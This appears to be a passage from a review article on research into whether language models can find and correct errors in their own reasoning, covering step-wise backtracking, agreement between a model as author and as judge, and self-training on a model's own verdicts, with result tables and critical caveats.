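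Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had models write one reasoning step at a time, with a marker at the end of each. If the answer is wrong, the model names the first wrong step by its number. The method deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there.

The experiments used eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Each model's choice of where to go back to was judged against the earliest step that any of three stronger models chose. The models went back far enough to remove the first error about 63% of the time, compared with about 42% for ordinary chains of thought, where they had to quote the passage that was wrong. Going back far enough made a successful correction two to four times as likely.

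The reference is imperfect because the three stronger models agreed on the exact step only 51% of the time. A model could also do well on this measure by always going back to the start, but the larger models often named the same step as the reference.

In the first set of experiments, the model got an outside signal whenever its answer was wrong. These are the accuracies for GPT-OSS-120B in per cent:

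| Test set | Ordinary chain | One step at a time | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 (maths competition) | 57.5 | 75 | 92.5 |
| AIME (harder competition) | 24 | 65 | 70 |
| Hardest MATH problems | 42 | 54 | 73 |
| CommonsenseQA | 84 | 79 | 94 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45 | 66 | 79 |

The total gains are impressive, but on AIME, 41 of the 46 points came from writing one step at a time, before the model had corrected anything. The outside signal also makes guessing worthwhile, as it did in the earlier studies that Huang and colleagues criticised. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, rose from 22% to 63% on GPQA, where it could try one option after another, but only from 5% to 12% on AIME, where it had to produce a number. Samanta and colleagues report that their method usually beat a majority vote among ten samples, but the vote had no outside signal. A fairer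 comparison would be with pass@10, which also counts a question as solved if any attempt is right.

Without the outside signal, the model had to decide for itself whether its answer was wrong, and the earlier problem returned. A single check flagged 68% of wrong answers but also 33% of right ones. The revisions that followed made 10.9% of the initially right answers wrong and corrected 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. If the same rates applied at every level of accuracy, revising would help only a model that was right less than about 36% of the time, because a more accurate model has more right answers that revising could make wrong.

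Checking each answer nine times didn't solve this problem. Revising only the answers that all nine checks rejected made 6.0% of the right answers wrong and corrected 3.5% of the wrong ones.

Samanta and colleagues then made the method return to the original answer if the model flags an answer but can't find a wrong step, or if it reaches the maximum number of rounds without approving an answer. With this safeguard, the method produced a net gain in nearly every round and beat two earlier ways of revising answers on every model except the smallest. They chose the safeguard by looking at which outcomes had most often turned right answers into wrong ones. This required known answers, but the method can apply the rule without them.

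Finding the wrong step also doesn't guarantee a good replacement. When Kim and colleagues used the marks from Veracity Search's training method to correct natural reasoning chains, accuracy rose by less than two points.

### When author and judge agree

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) studied whether a model applies an idea the same way when it writes something and when it judges what it wrote. For instance, a model gives an example of a concept and later has to say whether that example is valid. The test doesn't require a known correct answer, because it measures only whether the two responses are consistent.

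The study covered ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 491 concepts. Some tests are easier to pass by chance than others, so the researchers adjusted the agreement rate $C$ for the rate $c$ expected from guessing:

$$C_{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{C - c}{1 - c}$$

A model that is consistent with itself 80% of the time on a yes-or-no test has an adjusted score of 0.6. Average scores on the six tests about examples and properties of concepts ranged from 0.60 to 0.91, so even these models' answers sometimes contradicted what they had just written.

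Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared each model's agreement with itself to how often it repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. After adjusting for accuracy on a medical exam, models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of the mistakes. In the fitted equation, an agreement score 0.2 higher corresponds to about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

This link comes from differences among only ten models, and the evidence is modest (p = 0.036). Within a single model, agreement on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it. The link also became much weaker when the researchers left out one of the twelve tests, which concerned right answers with incomplete reasons. A tendency to answer "yes" could also raise a model's agreement score, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from agreement. The study doesn't establish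 that agreement causes mistakes, but it does give a good reason not to choose a model for checking its own work just because its verdicts match its answers.

### Self-training without correct answers

A model's verdicts might still be useful as training data if they are somewhat better than chance. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using puzzles where the model has to work out from people's statements which of them are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie.

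The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and checked each one many times. With a threshold of 0.6, a solution counted as right if it passed at least 60% of its checks and wrong if it failed at least 60%. The method discarded the rest, then trained the model to prefer the solutions labelled right. Raising the threshold made the labels more accurate, but a very high one left too little training data. In a second version, the model revised solutions that had failed, and the training used pairs of a failed solution and a revision that passed.

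The models were from Google's Gemma 3 family. They trained on puzzles with two or three people, and the test puzzles had up to eight. These are the accuracies in per cent, using the best of four thresholds for the third column:

| Size | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts and revision | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
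| 12 billion | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The 12-billion-parameter model did nearly as well when trained on its own verdicts as when trained on correct answers. But the training on correct answers didn't include revision and could probably have gone further. When the 4-billion-parameter model trained on easy puzzles and then on harder ones, it reached 44.8% with its own verdicts and 53.3% with correct answers. For the smallest model, training lowered accuracy at three of the four thresholds.

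Gains were also smaller outside these puzzles. After training on a broad collection of reasoning problems, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and stayed at about 89% on GSM8K. Qi and colleagues think the model's verdicts are less reliable on open-ended problems, where a wrong solution can look reasonable in many ways.

In the same study, training on the model's own verdicts improved the accuracy of single answers but left pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, largely unchanged. The model became more likely to give right answers it could already find, but it didn't learn to solve many new problems.

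### What still needs an outside check

The early results partly reflected weak models and poor prompts. Small models can learn to judge maths solutions better, and writing one step at a time helps models find where they went wrong. Self-training can also work without access to correct answers, at least on logic puzzles and with a model that is already fairly good at them.

Models still reject right answers when checking their own solutions, although returning to the first answer in doubtful cases limits the damage. There has been less progress on errors that a model both makes and approves consistently. Chen and colleagues' training left out the problems where such errors are most likely, and having the same model check again mostly produces the same verdict. Comparing the solution with a known correct answer, or testing it with a program, can reveal these errors. A formal solver can too,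 but only if the model has translated the problem correctly.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Mancoridis and Hitzig's study used the newest models of the group, but it didn't measure how well they find errors in their own solutions. GPT-6-Astra has located errors in wrong solutions without seeing the reference answers, but that doesn't show how often it would object to a correct solution. Because a checker that rejects everything also catches every error, a useful test would measure both how often a model catches its own errors and how often it rejects its own correct solutions.
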